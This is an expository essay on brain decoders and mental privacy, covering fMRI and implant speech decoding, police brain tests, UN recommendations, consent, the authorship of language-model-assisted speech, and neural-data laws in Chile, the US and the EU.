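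These participants only had to block out a story playing through their headphones, whereas a suspect has to hide something she already knows while an examiner keeps bringing it up. If he asks where she threw the bag, she may think of the river before she can start naming animals. The experiments did not test whether people can hold back a memory when questioned about it. Doctrow's article also mentions that the training recordings came from members of the lab, who presumably understood the decoder better than a suspect would.

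Resistance may also go unnoticed if the decoder has a stronger language model. One system by Suvakovic and colleagues did as well on blank scans as on real ones. A system like that might produce a plausible sentence no matter how hard the suspect thought about animals, and the police could mistake the sentence for hers.

Tang's team also tried decoders on people whose scans had not been used in training. The results were unintelligible, according to UT Austin's *Brain Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories in People’s Minds*, and Smithsonian Magazine quotes the study's finding that such decoders "performed barely above chance". Training a decoder for one person took 16 hours of scanning over 15 sessions, and the person had to lie still during the scans. Nobody could do that in secret, and it would be very hard to do by force.

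### An hour of silent films

Tang and Huth then set out to reduce the training. Their reason was medical, since people with aphasia may be unable to follow 16 hours of podcasts. Tang and Huth (2024), in *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, describe the method, which they tested on three people, treating each in turn as the newcomer:

1. The other two people listen to ten hours of stories, and the researchers train a decoder for each of them.
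2. All three watch the same silent films or hear the same stories. A program called a converter learns to predict the other two people's brain activity from the newcomer's.
3. The newcomer hears a new story. The converter translates her scans into the activity the other two would probably have shown, and their decoders turn that into text.

With 70 minutes of silent films for the second step, the decoded text matched the meaning of the new story by 8.3 standard deviations more than chance. With 70 minutes of stories, the figure was 9.2. A decoder trained on ten hours of the newcomer's own scans reached 15.3, but the borrowed decoders did better than decoders trained only on her scans when both used the same amount of her data. These figures measure how far the match exceeded chance, so they don't mean that over half the text was right.

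*Improved Brain Decoder Holds Promise for Communication in People With Aphasia* (Airhart, 2025) describes the version of the decoder that Tang and Huth published in *Current Biology* in 2025. Training it takes about an hour of short films, such as Pixar cartoons. Participants still have to cooperate with the training, and they can still make the results unusable by thinking other thoughts.

So the newcomer must still agree to something, but it may look harmless. Suppose a student volunteers for a study of how the brain responds to cartoons. Anyone who obtains her scans, and has scans of other people watching the same cartoons, could use them to adapt a language decoder to her. Tang and Huth themselves point out that the kind of data a person gives no longer indicates the kind someone can decode from her, and they call for new rights and regulations to protect mental privacy.

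The student would keep some protection, because anyone who wanted to learn what she is thinking would have to put her back in a scanner, where she could resist. The method also worked on only three people. However, Wang (2025) describes a decoder designed to work across people, languages and types of recording, tested on 159 participants in four languages.

### When an implant picks up inner speech

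People know when they are in an fMRI scanner, but an implant stays in its user's head all day. She wants it to work, so the danger is that it will print words she meant to keep to herself. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025) investigated this in four people with microelectrode arrays in the motor cortex. Three had ALS and one had survived a stroke. Three could still make sounds, though strangers couldn't understand them, and the fourth, a man on a ventilator, could move only his eyes.

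The researchers began with seven one-syllable words, which participants tried to say, imagined saying, heard and read. Random guessing would be right 14.3% of the time. For one woman, a simple program identified 72.6% of the words she imagined saying and 97.9% of those she tried to say aloud. For another, it identified 92.1% of the words she heard and 80% of those she tried to say. An implant meant for speaking might therefore also pick up what a visitor says to its user.

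Three participants then silently spoke whole sentences that the researchers had given them, and the system decoded these in real time.

| Vocabulary | Participants | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 words | Three | 14%, 24% and 33% |
| 125,000 words | Two | From 26% to 54% |

The 14% figure comes from the man with ALS whose home use Card and colleagues followed. His latest decoder gets fewer than one word in a hundred wrong when he tries to speak sentences shown on a screen, even with the large vocabulary. All three still preferred inner speech, because it took less effort and made them look more natural. Users may therefore have good reasons to choose the method that exposes more of their private speech.

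When the researchers trained a decoder only on attempted speech, it also decoded inner speech better than chance in all three people, presumably because imagined words produce a weaker version of the same patterns. Better-than-chance decoding is far less accurate than what a readable sentence requires, and Kunz and colleagues note that an earlier implant was highly selective without special precautions. But engineers can't assume that training a decoder only on attempted speech will prevent it from decoding inner speech.

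### Counting without being told to

Participants in these tests used inner speech because they were told to. To find out whether an implant could also pick up inner speech without that instruction, Kunz and colleagues designed tasks in which people tend to talk to themselves.

In one experiment, a woman memorised a row of three arrows and then moved a joystick in those directions. Many people would remember such a row by repeating something like "up, right, up". A program could decode each arrow's direction from her brain activity. It could not do so when she had only one arrow to remember, or when she copied a drawing made of three lines, although she made similar hand movements. The signal was also stronger when the researchers told her to remember the arrows in words. These results suggest that the signal came from inner speech, although the effect was weaker in a second participant.

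In the counting task, two participants looked at a grid of coloured shapes and counted those of one kind. The researchers gave them no instruction about inner speech. They decoded the recordings with a language model that contained only numbers and chose each one independently. This was a sensible precaution, because an ordinary language model rates "three" as likely after "one, two" and could have produced a perfect count without using the recordings.

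The decoded numbers tended to rise as each trial went on. The slope was 0.48 for one participant and 0.33 for the other, whereas a perfect transcript of counting would rise by one with each word. The researchers found no rise when they ran the same analysis on silently spoken sentences. With the ordinary large-vocabulary language model, the decoder found an average of only 0.45 numbers per counting trial for one participant and two for the other, so it missed most of the count.

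The researchers also asked participants to think about things like a favourite film quotation, or to clear their minds. The decoder produced more words when people were thinking in words than when they tried to think of nothing, but most of the output was gibberish. Kunz and colleagues chose not to publish the decoded sentences because they couldn't tell whether they matched what anyone had thought. That was wise, since readers would probably have taken the few plausible phrases for the participants' thoughts.

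### Two locks and who holds the key

Kunz and colleagues tested two ways to keep inner speech private. For implants that decode attempted speech, they trained a decoder on both attempted and inner speech but labelled every inner sentence as silence. The decoder can learn the difference because trying to speak shifts the overall level of activity in the motor cortex, whatever the word. The shift appeared even in the man who could move only his eyes. On stored recordings, the retrained decoder handled attempted speech as well as before and largely ignored inner speech. The researchers had not yet tested it live.

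An implant that decodes inner speech needs a different safeguard, because it can't ignore the signal it is meant to use. The user of one such implant unlocks the decoder by silently saying a keyword. In live tests with one woman, the system made the right decision 98.75% of the time, which fits 79 correct out of 80. With so few trials, the true error rate could be from almost zero to nearly 7%.

That figure combines two kinds of mistake that affect a user very differently. If the system misses the keyword, she has to think it again, but if it unlocks by accident, her family may read a remark she wanted to keep to herself. A short test also provides little evidence of how often a device would unlock by accident over months of ordinary thinking. Once she has unlocked the device, the keyword doesn't protect her until she locks it again.

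Both safeguards control what the decoder prints, but the electrodes keep recording. The keyword system must monitor inner speech continuously to detect the keyword. Whoever controls the software could remove the lock or send the recordings to another decoder. The training method carries a similar risk because engineers must collect examples of inner speech to teach a decoder to ignore it. Anyone who replaced the label "silence" on those examples with the actual words could use them to train a decoder that reads inner speech.

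These protections are still valuable against accidents for a woman at home with a trustworthy supplier. They would protect her less well from a supplier that wanted her data, and hardly at all from a government that could order the supplier to switch them off. Designers could make the locks harder to remove by having the implant itself discard signals while locked, but the implant would still need to process enough inner speech to recognise the keyword.

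### Brain tests in police work

Police have tested suspects' brains for years with methods much simpler than sentence decoders. In Brain Electrical Oscillation Signature (BEOS) profiling, which police use in India, the suspect wears an EEG headset and listens to statements about the crime while software looks for signs that she experienced the events (Inside BCI, 2026). She doesn't have to answer or press a button, so the test needs less cooperation than the story decoder.

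Jonathan Moens (2026) reports in *The New York Times* that Indian investigators have used BEOS in hundreds of cases, including murder, rape and terrorism. Its scientific basis is thin, the international scientific community has not validated it, and a committee set up by the Indian government judged it unfavourably in 2008. Dubai's police announced in 2021 that a memory test based on the P300 response had helped them solve a murder, but one solved case can't show how often the test is wrong.

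The results of a memory test can be hard to interpret. A suspect may react to "I threw the bag in the river" because she did it, because she saw someone else do it, or because detectives have repeatedly mentioned the river to her. Software meant to detect experience must distinguish these cases. To check whether it can, researchers need to test it on people whose involvement they know for certain, but real investigations seldom provide that certainty.

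Even a fairly accurate test can mislead when most of the people tested are innocent. Suppose a test flags 90% of those who took part in a crime and wrongly flags 10% of those who didn't. If police use it on 20 people, one of whom is guilty, it will on average flag 0.9 guilty people and 1.9 innocent ones, so a flagged person has only about a one in three chance of being guilty. BEOS hasn't been independently validated, so a court doesn't have the error rates needed for this calculation.

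In 2010 India's Supreme Court ruled that forcing anyone to take a related brain-wave test, a polygraph or a "truth drug" interview violates the constitutional protection against self-incrimination. It also ruled that the results cannot be admitted as evidence on their own. According to Moens, no Indian court officially recognises BEOS results. Those results can still cause harm before a trial, because detectives who believe them may press the suspect for a confession or stop looking for anyone else.

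The ruling still permits a test if the suspect consents before a magistrate, and Inside BCI notes that some suspects ask for one to clear their names. A test may help an innocent suspect who passes, but these requests also put pressure on other suspects, who can look as if they have something to hide if they decline.

### The Secretary-General's recommendations

In a report to the General Assembly dated 27 August 2026 (A/81/351), UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended that states prohibit all compulsory or coercive use of neurotechnology in their justice systems. The ban would cover lie detection, predictions about a person, interventions that alter brain activity, unlawful monitoring, and decoders that "claim to read thoughts, intentions or memories".

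Freedom of thought may not clearly protect a suspect when a decoder gets her thoughts wrong. The word "claim" in Guterres's wording avoids this problem, because police could not defend a compulsory scan by arguing that the device doesn't really read minds, and the suspect would not have to prove that its output was false. The ban would also go further than European human rights law, which Ligthart and colleagues think could allow some forced brain-reading.

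Inside BCI describes several other recommendations:

- Courts should not accept neural data obtained through torture, ill-treatment or a violation of freedom of thought or opinion.
- Consent should be informed, explicit and revocable, and the person should have access to an independent lawyer of her own choosing.
- Independent scientists should review brain-based evidence before a court admits it, including whether it suits the person and setting concerned.
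- States should give neural data the highest level of legal protection and limit its sale and reuse.

None of this binds governments, and the report sets no timetable. It also allows voluntary tests, but recommends that courts examine any claim of consent very strictly because justice settings are coercive by nature. This scrutiny would help a suspect whom detectives had talked into a test more than one who felt she had to volunteer because her co-defendant had.

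A ban on forced scans would not cover recordings that already exist. *Could your brain data be used against you?* (Global Issues, 2026) reports Guterres's warning that governments could obtain data from gaming and wellness headsets or use it in court. Chile and several US states already had laws on neural data when UN News (2025) wrote that makers of consumer devices were free to sell or pass on such data without restriction, so that claim was too sweeping. Still, in many places a detective might find it easier to ask a company for a suspect's recordings than to make new ones.

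Police interest in the technology is unlikely to disappear. INTERPOL and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime have opened a joint consultation on the opportunities and risks of neurotechnology in law enforcement. According to the University of Ottawa's *UN report cites Professor Jennifer Chandler's research on neuroscientific evidence in law*, the Secretary-General's report notes that Canadian courts have already considered neuroscientific evidence in criminal and civil cases without treating it as decisive.

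### Saying yes under pressure

Outside the justice system, people are usually asked to use neurotechnology rather than ordered to. Ligthart and Istace (2025), in *Guiding Principles for States on Human Rights*, list schools, workplaces and armed forces among the places that use it or may come to. *Neurotechnology and Human Rights*, an audit of the risks, names workplace rights as one of the six most exposed areas. People in these settings can sign a consent form without having much choice.

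Suppose a haulage firm invites its drivers to wear headsets that detect drowsiness. The headsets may prevent crashes, and the firm promises not to punish anyone who declines. But once 45 of its 50 drivers have agreed, the other five are conspicuous, and each may worry that the good routes will go to those who agreed. A driver who accepts can't rely on the animal trick either. She could hardly keep it up through a nine-hour shift, and if the headset measures attention, it would record her resistance as a lapse in attention.

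Pupils have even less power. Parents usually consent for them, and a nine-year-old whose classmates all wear headbands is unlikely to refuse. Parents may not know what they have agreed to, since over half of the companies that Genser and colleagues studied had no public document mentioning the brain data their products collect. If the headbands measure concentration, a child who daydreams to keep her thoughts private will get a low score.

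Participants in a medical trial can feel pressure to accept new requests because they depend on the device. A paralysed woman may have joined a trial freely, but two years later the implant may be her only fast way to talk to her children. If the researchers then ask to add an inner-speech experiment or install a decoder that stores more data, she may fear that refusing would mean losing the device, even if they have no intention of taking it away. They could reduce that fear by guaranteeing in writing that she can keep her present decoder whatever she decides, and by having someone outside the team ask her.

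### New software for old recordings

Resistance and keywords work only while a recording is being made or decoded with the person's participation. Someone scanned in 2019 cannot disrupt the decoding of that scan by thinking about animals now. If better software later reveals something new in the scan, her only protections are the terms she agreed to at the time and the rules that govern the data.

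Researchers already apply new methods to old recordings. Other teams had publicly released seven of the nine datasets that d'Ascoli and colleagues used to test their word decoder. The new decoder consistently outperformed earlier methods, though word timing accounts for part of its accuracy. The researchers were recovering words that volunteers had read or heard in an experiment, so the reanalysis revealed little about the volunteers themselves. Reanalysing recordings of people's own thoughts would be more troubling.

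Kunz and colleagues have put the recordings needed to reproduce their findings in a public archive. This lets other scientists check a result that matters to people who can't speak. But if the files include the sessions in which participants thought about prompts, someone with a better decoder could try to reconstruct the sentences that the researchers chose not to publish. Anyone trying to identify the participants would have few people to search through, and the paper gives each participant's age, illness and date of surgery.

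One common solution is broad consent, in which participants agree to future research without knowing what it will be. The Canadian institute that Addis and colleagues studied asked for it, and nearly everyone agreed. Adults may reasonably accept an unknown risk for the sake of science, and asking them again for every project would stop much useful work. But someone who agreed to share brain scans taken while she watched cartoons probably imagined further studies of vision. Tang and Huth's converter makes it possible to use those scans for decoding language, a use different enough that her earlier consent is a weak justification for it.

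Guterres wants consent to be revocable, but a participant can't recall files that other laboratories have already downloaded. An archive could instead keep sensitive recordings on its own computers, let researchers send their programs there, and contact participants before anyone ran a new kind of decoder. This would slow the sharing that Muñoz wants to protect. The archive would also have to decide for participants who had died, and those with a disease like ALS may die within a few years of the recording.

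## Whose words they are when a language model completes them

People who cannot speak have the most to gain from a language model that finishes their sentences. Those who type to talk usually manage 12 to 18 words a minute, as Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues report in *I, Robot?* (2025), while ordinary speech runs at 125 to 185. By the time someone has typed a joke, the conversation has often moved on. A language model can narrow that gap by guessing what the user wants to say, but each guess makes it less clear whose sentence it is.

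A language model can help a user to different degrees. It can correct "gardem" to "garden", a word the user nearly produced, or suggest "garden" to complete a sentence she has started with "take me to the". It can also suggest whole replies to what a visitor has just said, or rewrite the user's rough message in her usual style.

Shenderuk-Zhidkov and Hramov (2026), in *Large Language Models as a Semantic Interface and Ethical Mediator*, describe a more extreme version. A BCI detects little more than whether the user agrees or refuses, and a model trained on her writing turns that into a full sentence. They warn of "agency erosion in translation", in which the BCI reduces a complicated state of mind to a yes or no and the model adds detail that she never supplied. A grudging yes could come out as a warm one, and her friends would have little reason to doubt it because it sounds like her.

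### Spelling with suggestions

In *MindChat*, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) built a speller that offers both words and whole sentences. The user looks at one of 40 keys on a screen, each flickering at its own rhythm, and the program identifies the key from 1.5 seconds of EEG. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, then reads the text so far and the preceding conversation, and suggests five words and two sentences. The user can pick a suggestion, type another letter, undo, delete, or press "enter" to finish.

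Ten people with no experience of BCIs copied sentences from everyday and healthcare conversations. With suggestions, they needed an average of 13 selections and 98 seconds per sentence. A simulation with the same decoding accuracy but no suggestions averaged 36 selections and 146 seconds. Because the researchers had chosen the sentences, the experiment couldn't show whether suggestions change what people say. They might, judging by one of the paper's examples. After "my favorite sport is", GPT-4o suggested soccer, basketball, tennis, baseball and swimming, and both of its full sentences named soccer. A user whose favorite sport is fencing would have to start spelling the word, at about seven seconds a key.

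*ChatBCI* (Hong, Wang and Najafizadeh, 2024) let people make up sentences using an EEG speller that shows ten suggestions from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Seven healthy volunteers first copied sentences they had composed themselves, which took 10.4 minutes on average with suggestions and 27.6 without. They then improvised a sentence beginning with "H", using as many suggestions as possible. One volunteer produced "home decor magazine subscription trends design ideas from modern renovations and interior design layouts". The volunteer had selected every word correctly, but seems unlikely to have set out to say this.

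The instructions encouraged this drift, and the volunteers had nothing in particular to communicate. Hong and colleagues still consider improvising closer to real use than copying, partly because a message can succeed in different words if it conveys the same thought. But they had no record of what the volunteers had wanted to say, so they couldn't check whether the messages conveyed it.

Another volunteer wrote "his friends were caring supportive and loyal" in seven selections and reported that one selection was a mistake. The sentence needs all seven, so the mistake is apparently still in it, but a reader cannot tell where it is.

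### Intending, stopping and endorsing

*Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech* (Maslen and Rainey, 2020), written before language models became this capable, discusses three things that could make decoded words a person's own: she intended them, she could have stopped them, or she endorses them afterwards.

The intention test is harder to apply than it seems, because people often begin to speak with what Maslen and Rainey call "hazy intentions". A woman may know that she wants to disagree before she has chosen any words, so she has no finished sentence to compare with the output. Speakers sometimes discover what they want to say by saying it, which makes their output harder to check than the movement of a brain-controlled wheelchair, whose user can easily tell whether it took her to the door.

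The stopping test works well for text messages, because the sender sees a draft and has to press "send". Continuous decoded speech has no draft, so Maslen and Rainey want users to have a veto that halts a sentence partway through, though the listener may already have heard the damaging part.

Maslen and Rainey's account of ownership relies on endorsement. Decoded speech belongs to the user if, after reflecting on it and knowing that the device influenced it, she would accept it as consistent with her values, desires and beliefs. If it is out of character, she must be able to give other reasons for accepting it. It doesn't matter who found the words, since people say "you took the words out of my mouth" when someone else puts their thought well. On the same account, a perfectly decoded intrusive thought may not be hers. But Maslen and Rainey acknowledge that people take cues about what they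 think from hearing themselves speak, so a user may endorse a sentence partly because the device has just said it in her voice.

### "I agree to the operation"

Suppose a surgeon asks a woman with ALS whether she wants an operation. She is exhausted, and the signal from her implant is weak. The signal favours "I object to the operation" over "I agree to the operation" by 2 to 1. The language model has learned from text in which patients usually agree, and its prior favours "agree" by 20 to 1. With the prior at full weight, the combined odds are 10 to 1 for "agree", so the device gives that sentence a probability of 91% and speaks it.

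If she was trying to object, the sentence fails the intention test. But evidence of 2 to 1 is too weak to show that she was. She may have meant to agree, or she may have only vaguely wanted to tell the surgeon she needed some kind of help. The surgeon can't tell from the sentence which she meant, so he doesn't yet know whether he has her consent.

If the device had played the sentence to her privately and waited three seconds for a veto, she could have stopped it. But a patient who dozes off, or whose veto the decoder misses, has not agreed to surgery. A chance to object is a reasonable safeguard for small talk, but she should have to actively confirm the sentence before it counts as consent to an operation.

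Endorsement looks more promising, but it matters how the surgeon asks for it. If he asks "Did you mean that?" and she replies through the same decoder, the model will probably rate "yes" as likely because it follows "I agree", so the second answer could repeat the first error. She needs a separate channel, such as an eye movement, and her endorsement must come before the operation. Even if she is glad of it a month later, the surgeon had no permission when he operated.

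Chandler, Van der Loos and colleagues (2022) explain in *Brain Computer Interfaces and Communication Disabilities* that a doctor who acts on invalid consent may commit a civil wrong or a crime. The law often excuses a reasonable mistake about consent, but typically only if the doctor took reasonable steps to verify it, and nobody has established what those steps are for a speech decoder. In Canada, only the patient can consent to an assisted death or to donating a kidney while alive.

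Chandler and colleagues also cite the neurologist James Bernat, who thinks yes-or-no answers are inadequate for decisions such as ending life support, which require detailed and repeated discussion. A language model makes such discussion practical for the patient, but also makes it less certain that the words are hers.

The medical team could reduce the uncertainty by making the model neutral between the two answers. In this example, the device would give "I object" a probability of 67%, which is too low to act on, and ask again. If five attempts each favoured the same answer by 2 to 1, and their errors were independent, the combined odds would be 32 to 1, a probability of 97%. Errors on one tiring afternoon are unlikely to be independent, so the team should spread the attempts over several days. It should also ask the question both ways ("Shall we go ahead?" and "Shall we leave it?") and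 invite her to explain her reasons.

### Promises, wills and defamation

How much each of the three tests matters depends on what the sentence is used for. The table gives an ethical assessment, and the law on each point varies between countries.

| What the sentence does | She intended it | She could have stopped it | She endorses it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consents to surgery | Necessary | Not enough | Counts only before the operation |
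| Makes a promise | Binds her | May justify the listener in relying on it | Turns a decoding error into a real promise |
| Makes a will | Necessary, but hard to prove after her death | Weak evidence | Strong evidence if witnesses are present |
| Defames someone | Makes her responsible for the accusation | May show carelessness | Makes the accusation hers |

Someone who receives a promise may act on it. If the device outputs "you can have my car" to her brother and he sells his own, he has a fair complaint, especially if she could easily have stopped the sentence. By the time a family argues about the words of a will, the only person who could endorse them is dead, so evidence that she endorsed them has to be collected while she is alive.

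An error by the device could defame someone. Suppose she tries to say "my carer feels for me" and the device announces "my carer steals from me". Chandler and colleagues note that legal responsibility usually requires a voluntary act. Someone who uses an unreliable device could still be negligent if the harm was foreseeable, but Chandler and colleagues expect courts would often find the use reasonable when she has no other way to speak. Maslen and Rainey add that a user can be to blame for letting the device produce a harmful sentence without being to blame for what the sentence says. The company that chose how much weight the device gives to the language model's prior also contributed to the accusation, and it could have tested for such errors in advance.

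Courts may also consider how many steps a user took to produce a message. Chandler and colleagues suggest that someone who selects several words or phrases through a BCI will seem to have acted more deliberately than someone who selects one. Suggestions save effort by reducing the number of selections, so they also remove some of the evidence of authorship. A user of Wang and Zhong's speller can send a whole suggested sentence with two selections, one to choose it and one to press "enter".

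### What developers and users worry about

van Stuijvenberg, Broekman and colleagues (2024), in *Developer perspectives on the ethics of AI-driven neural implants*, held focus groups with 19 people who develop implants for hearing, sight or speech. One speech developer feared that predictive models would express sentences the user had not specifically wanted, and that biases in the model would leak into her speech. Developers also wanted the devices to be fast and easy to use, which pulls the other way. Only five of the 19 worked on speech, and the groups met in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

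*Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses* (Sankaran, Moses and colleagues, 2023) treats speed and accuracy as part of a user's agency, because she needs both to converse fluently. A device that never guesses her words but takes two minutes to produce each sentence also limits what she can say.

People who use communication aids, known in the field as augmentative and alternative communication (AAC), seem to worry about different things than professionals do. According to a conference abstract from ISAAC, an international AAC society, professionals fear that language models will alter or invent content, while users worry about tone and about other people judging their authorship unfairly. In Communication Matters' *When the Conversation Doesn't Wait*, a user explains that they opted in to AI prompts because the pace of conversation is a barrier that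 accessibility audits don't detect. They take the question "whose words are these really" seriously but still use the prompts.

*I, Robot?* describes an experiment by its lead author, Tobias Weinberg, who has a speech impairment and talks by typing on his phone. He logged 19,764 of his own messages over seven months, trained a language model on them, and then used its suggestions for three months. The model captured his mix of English and Spanish, but it also suggested private details in front of people he wouldn't have shared them with. Its suggestions were also politer than he is, because he and his colleagues had kept swearing and dark humour out of the training data so that he could decide for himself when to use them. Weinberg is only one person, and he can use a full keyboard. Someone with a slower device would find it harder to reject a suggestion that was nearly right.

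### Proof that other speakers never have to give

Most people who write with AI are never asked to prove that the words are theirs. Nobody proposes to ignore an office worker's email because software finished her sentences. The novelist Rie Kudan won a major Japanese literary prize for a book and then said she had used ChatGPT in writing it. Researchers do study the effects on ordinary writers. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) describes how fluent suggestions can weaken a writer's sense of owning the text, and *The Assistant Erased You* (2026) examines whether AI rewriting blurs the stylistic habits that distinguish writers.

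Disabled speakers start from a worse position. AssistiveWare's *Let's look before we leap* (2025), written in the voice of people who use communication aids, points out that others already assume "we are not the source of our own communication". Requiring them to prove that their words are their own could turn that prejudice into a rule. It could also let a carer who attacked a woman go free, if a court won't accept testimony she gives through her device. Chandler and colleagues cite a survey in which 45% of 40 users of communication aids reported experiencing crime or abuse, often by professional staff.

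In an Arkansas case, a woman with cerebral palsy and intellectual disabilities used a Dynavox, a computer that speaks words and stored phrases, to testify that a man had sexually assaulted her. A rehabilitation worker had programmed statements into it after asking her yes-or-no questions. The trial judge excluded those statements as hearsay but allowed her answers to yes-or-no questions, and the jury convicted the man. The appeal court upheld the conviction, holding that testimony through the device was not hearsay because she was present and could answer directly with the words she wanted.

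There is also a serious case for checking whether the words are the user's own. In facilitated communication, a helper supports a disabled person's arm while she points to letters. The method has produced unreliable accusations of sexual abuse, and the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association opposes its use because the helper may be influencing the messages. Chandler and colleagues warn that a decoder with a predictive model could come close to facilitated communication. If the model writes the sentences, accepting them without question also silences the user, because people believe she has already spoken.

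A fair rule would apply to everyone and require more checks when more is at stake. In conversation, listeners should treat decoded words as the user's own, as they do with anyone's text messages. Doctors and lawyers already check that patients and clients understand and mean what they say before they have surgery or sign a will, and they can do the same for someone who uses a decoder. Any extra testing should be done on the device. Its maker can measure how often it replaces "object" with "agree", so that users don't each have to prove their honesty.

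### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Cost in speed | Effect on privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | Small, though it is one more thing to read | Listeners may see her hesitation |
| Confirmation before speech | One more selection: about 7 seconds in MindChat, 25 in ChatBCI | Little, if only she sees or hears the draft |
| Turning the language model off | About 48 seconds per sentence in MindChat | Better, because OpenAI no longer receives the conversation |
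| Stored logs | None | Severe if the device records everything |

A confidence display that shows only one number can mislead. In the operation example, it would show 91% even though the brain evidence pointed the other way. The display should give separate figures for the recording and the language model, which is easier when separate programs produce them. A score that everyone can see would also mark her speech as doubtful in a way that nobody else's is, so she should decide when to show it.

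Chandler and colleagues consider a mental on-off switch insufficient, because it turns on the output without checking its content. They favour letting the user hear and approve each message, or signal an error afterwards. The delay from approving messages is more noticeable on a fast implant than on a slow speller. For the man who has used an implant at home for nearly two years, a two-second check after each sentence would cut his speed from 56 words a minute to about 48.

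A user may also approve a sentence that isn't what she wanted to say. *A gap between reasons for skilled use of BCI speech devices* (2023) distinguishes a person's reasons for using a device in a certain way from her reasons for saying something. A tired user may approve "I'm fine" because correcting it would take two minutes. Designers can reduce this risk by making a sentence as easy to reject as to accept, and by offering a quick way to say "that's not quite it".

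*The ethics of speech ownership in the context of neural control* (2024) suggests that accuracy and transparency may matter more for simple messages about care, and speed and fluency for opinions and emotions. A user may need both within an hour, so she should be able to adjust the language model's strength herself. Turning the model down doesn't always make the text more faithful. When Hong and colleagues' volunteers spelled letter by letter, the accuracy of their selections fell from 89% to 78%. Two of the seven did not finish their sentence correctly, one because of failing concentration.

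Logs could settle a dispute over a will, but others can use them against the person who made them. Chandler and colleagues describe an Ohio man, Ross Compton, who said he had escaped from a house fire. Police obtained his pacemaker data, a cardiologist used it to challenge his story, and a court refused to exclude it. Logs also change what people say. While Weinberg was recording his messages, he swore and joked less, and he once went back to his old notes app to complain about a neighbour. A device could instead record only when its user turns the log on for a formal decision. It could then store the brain signal, the rejected alternatives and her confirmation under her control.

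## What current laws and UNESCO's standard cover

Chile's constitution and several US state laws now mention brain activity or neural data, and older privacy and health rules apply to much of the same information. To see how these rules would apply, suppose a woman buys an EEG headset to help her meditate at home. The headset records her brain activity, and a cloud service converts the recording into features, numerical summaries such as the strength of slow waves in each second. A language model uses the features to write "I can't see the point of any of this". The company infers from that sentence that she is depressed and adds the label to her profile.

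Nobody has shown that a consumer headset can decode a sentence like this, and the language model may have made it up. The company could still sell the label to an advertiser or an insurer, so the wearer needs protection whether or not she actually thought the sentence.

The table shows whether each law would give the information special protection, beyond what applies to any personal data. It assumes that the company is large enough for the law to apply, that it handles no genetic data, and that the woman uses the headset privately, without a doctor.

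| Law | EEG recording | Features | Decoded text | "Depressed" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile's constitution | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Colorado | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, as health data |
| California | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes, as health data |
| Montana | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| Connecticut | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes, as health data |
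| EU data protection law | Probably | Probably | Probably | Yes, as health data |
| EU AI Act | No | No | No | Possibly, as emotion recognition |
| Proposed MIND Act (US) | No | No | No | No |
| UNESCO's Recommendation | Yes, but not binding | Yes, but not binding | Yes, but not binding | Yes, but not binding |

Colorado and EU law protect a diagnosis of depression inferred from a brain recording more firmly than the recording itself, because rules on health information cover the diagnosis however a company arrived at it. Text decoded from the recording is harder to classify because it is neither a measurement nor a diagnosis.

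### Chile's amendment and the Emotiv ruling

Chile amended Article 19 of its constitution in October 2021. Under the new wording, science and technology must serve people and respect their physical and mental integrity. Legislators must regulate the use of technology on people and give special protection to brain activity and the information that comes from it. The last phrase is broad enough to include decoded text and the depression label, although a company could argue that words supplied by a language model don't come from the brain.

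The first major test was former senator Guido Girardi's case against EMOTIV, whose free licence gave him no access to his own headset recordings. According to *Girardi/Emotiv Inc* (2025), a summary by Mexico's Supreme Court (SCJN), he chose not to pay for the full version, recorded his brain activity anyway, and later learned what had happened to the data.

EMOTIV replied that Girardi had accepted its terms and that it used only data it had separated from users' identities. The Court of Appeals in Santiago rejected his claim in May 2023, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision on 9 August and held that EMOTIV had violated his rights to mental integrity and privacy. The Court reasoned that a company needs people's express consent to use their data for research, and that it cannot infer this consent from their acceptance of general terms or avoid the requirement by calling the data anonymous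 statistics. The Court also found that the headset was on sale without the necessary assessment by Chile's health authority or a customs certificate.

The Court ordered EMOTIV to delete everything it had stored about Girardi's use of the headset. The order did not cover other users' recordings. The Court also told the health and customs authorities to examine the product and take whatever action the law required.

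The ruling is less decisive for the neurorights debate than campaigners sometimes suggest. The Supreme Court cited the amendment, but it also relied on the older right to privacy and a 2006 law about scientific research on people. It might have reached the same result without the amendment, which would be consistent with Bublitz's argument about existing rights. The amendment didn't settle the case by itself, since it was already in force when the Court of Appeals ruled for the company, but it gave the Supreme Court an explicit reason to treat brain data with particular care.

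Chile has found it harder to turn the amendment into detailed rules. In *Neuroderechos en Chile*, Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri criticise the amendment, the ruling and a neurorights bill that was still pending when they wrote. Without a statute, a headset company has to guess from one judgment what its consent form should contain. Researchers have to guess too, and Ruiz and colleagues believe Chile's approach has already harmed research.

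Cornejo-Plaza and co-authors (2024) argue that Chilean and European data protection laws do not adequately protect neural data. Chile has since passed a new data protection law, which takes effect on 1 December 2026 and creates an agency that can investigate and fine companies. The law lists health and biometric data as sensitive but does not list brain data separately, so it clearly covers the depression label but less clearly covers the recording. For most headset users, an agency that handles complaints may still be more useful than a constitutional right they have to enforce in court.

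### Four American definitions

US federal health privacy law usually doesn't cover neural data recorded at home. Four states have tried to protect these recordings by adding neural data to their existing privacy laws. The votes were nearly unanimous. The Neurorights Foundation's *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* (2026) lists votes of 38–0 and 76–0 in California, and 99–0 and 49–1 in Montana.

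| State | In force since | What it protects | Data inferred from other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | Information from measuring "the activity of an individual's central or peripheral nervous systems" | Not mentioned in the definition |
| California | January 2025 | Information "generated by measuring the activity of a consumer's central or peripheral nervous system" | Excluded if "inferred from nonneural information" |
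| Montana | October 2025 | Information "captured by neurotechnologies", from measuring the nervous system, or associated with neural activity | "Nonneural information" excluded |
| Connecticut | July 2026 | Information "generated by measuring the activity of an individual's central nervous system" | Not mentioned in the definition |

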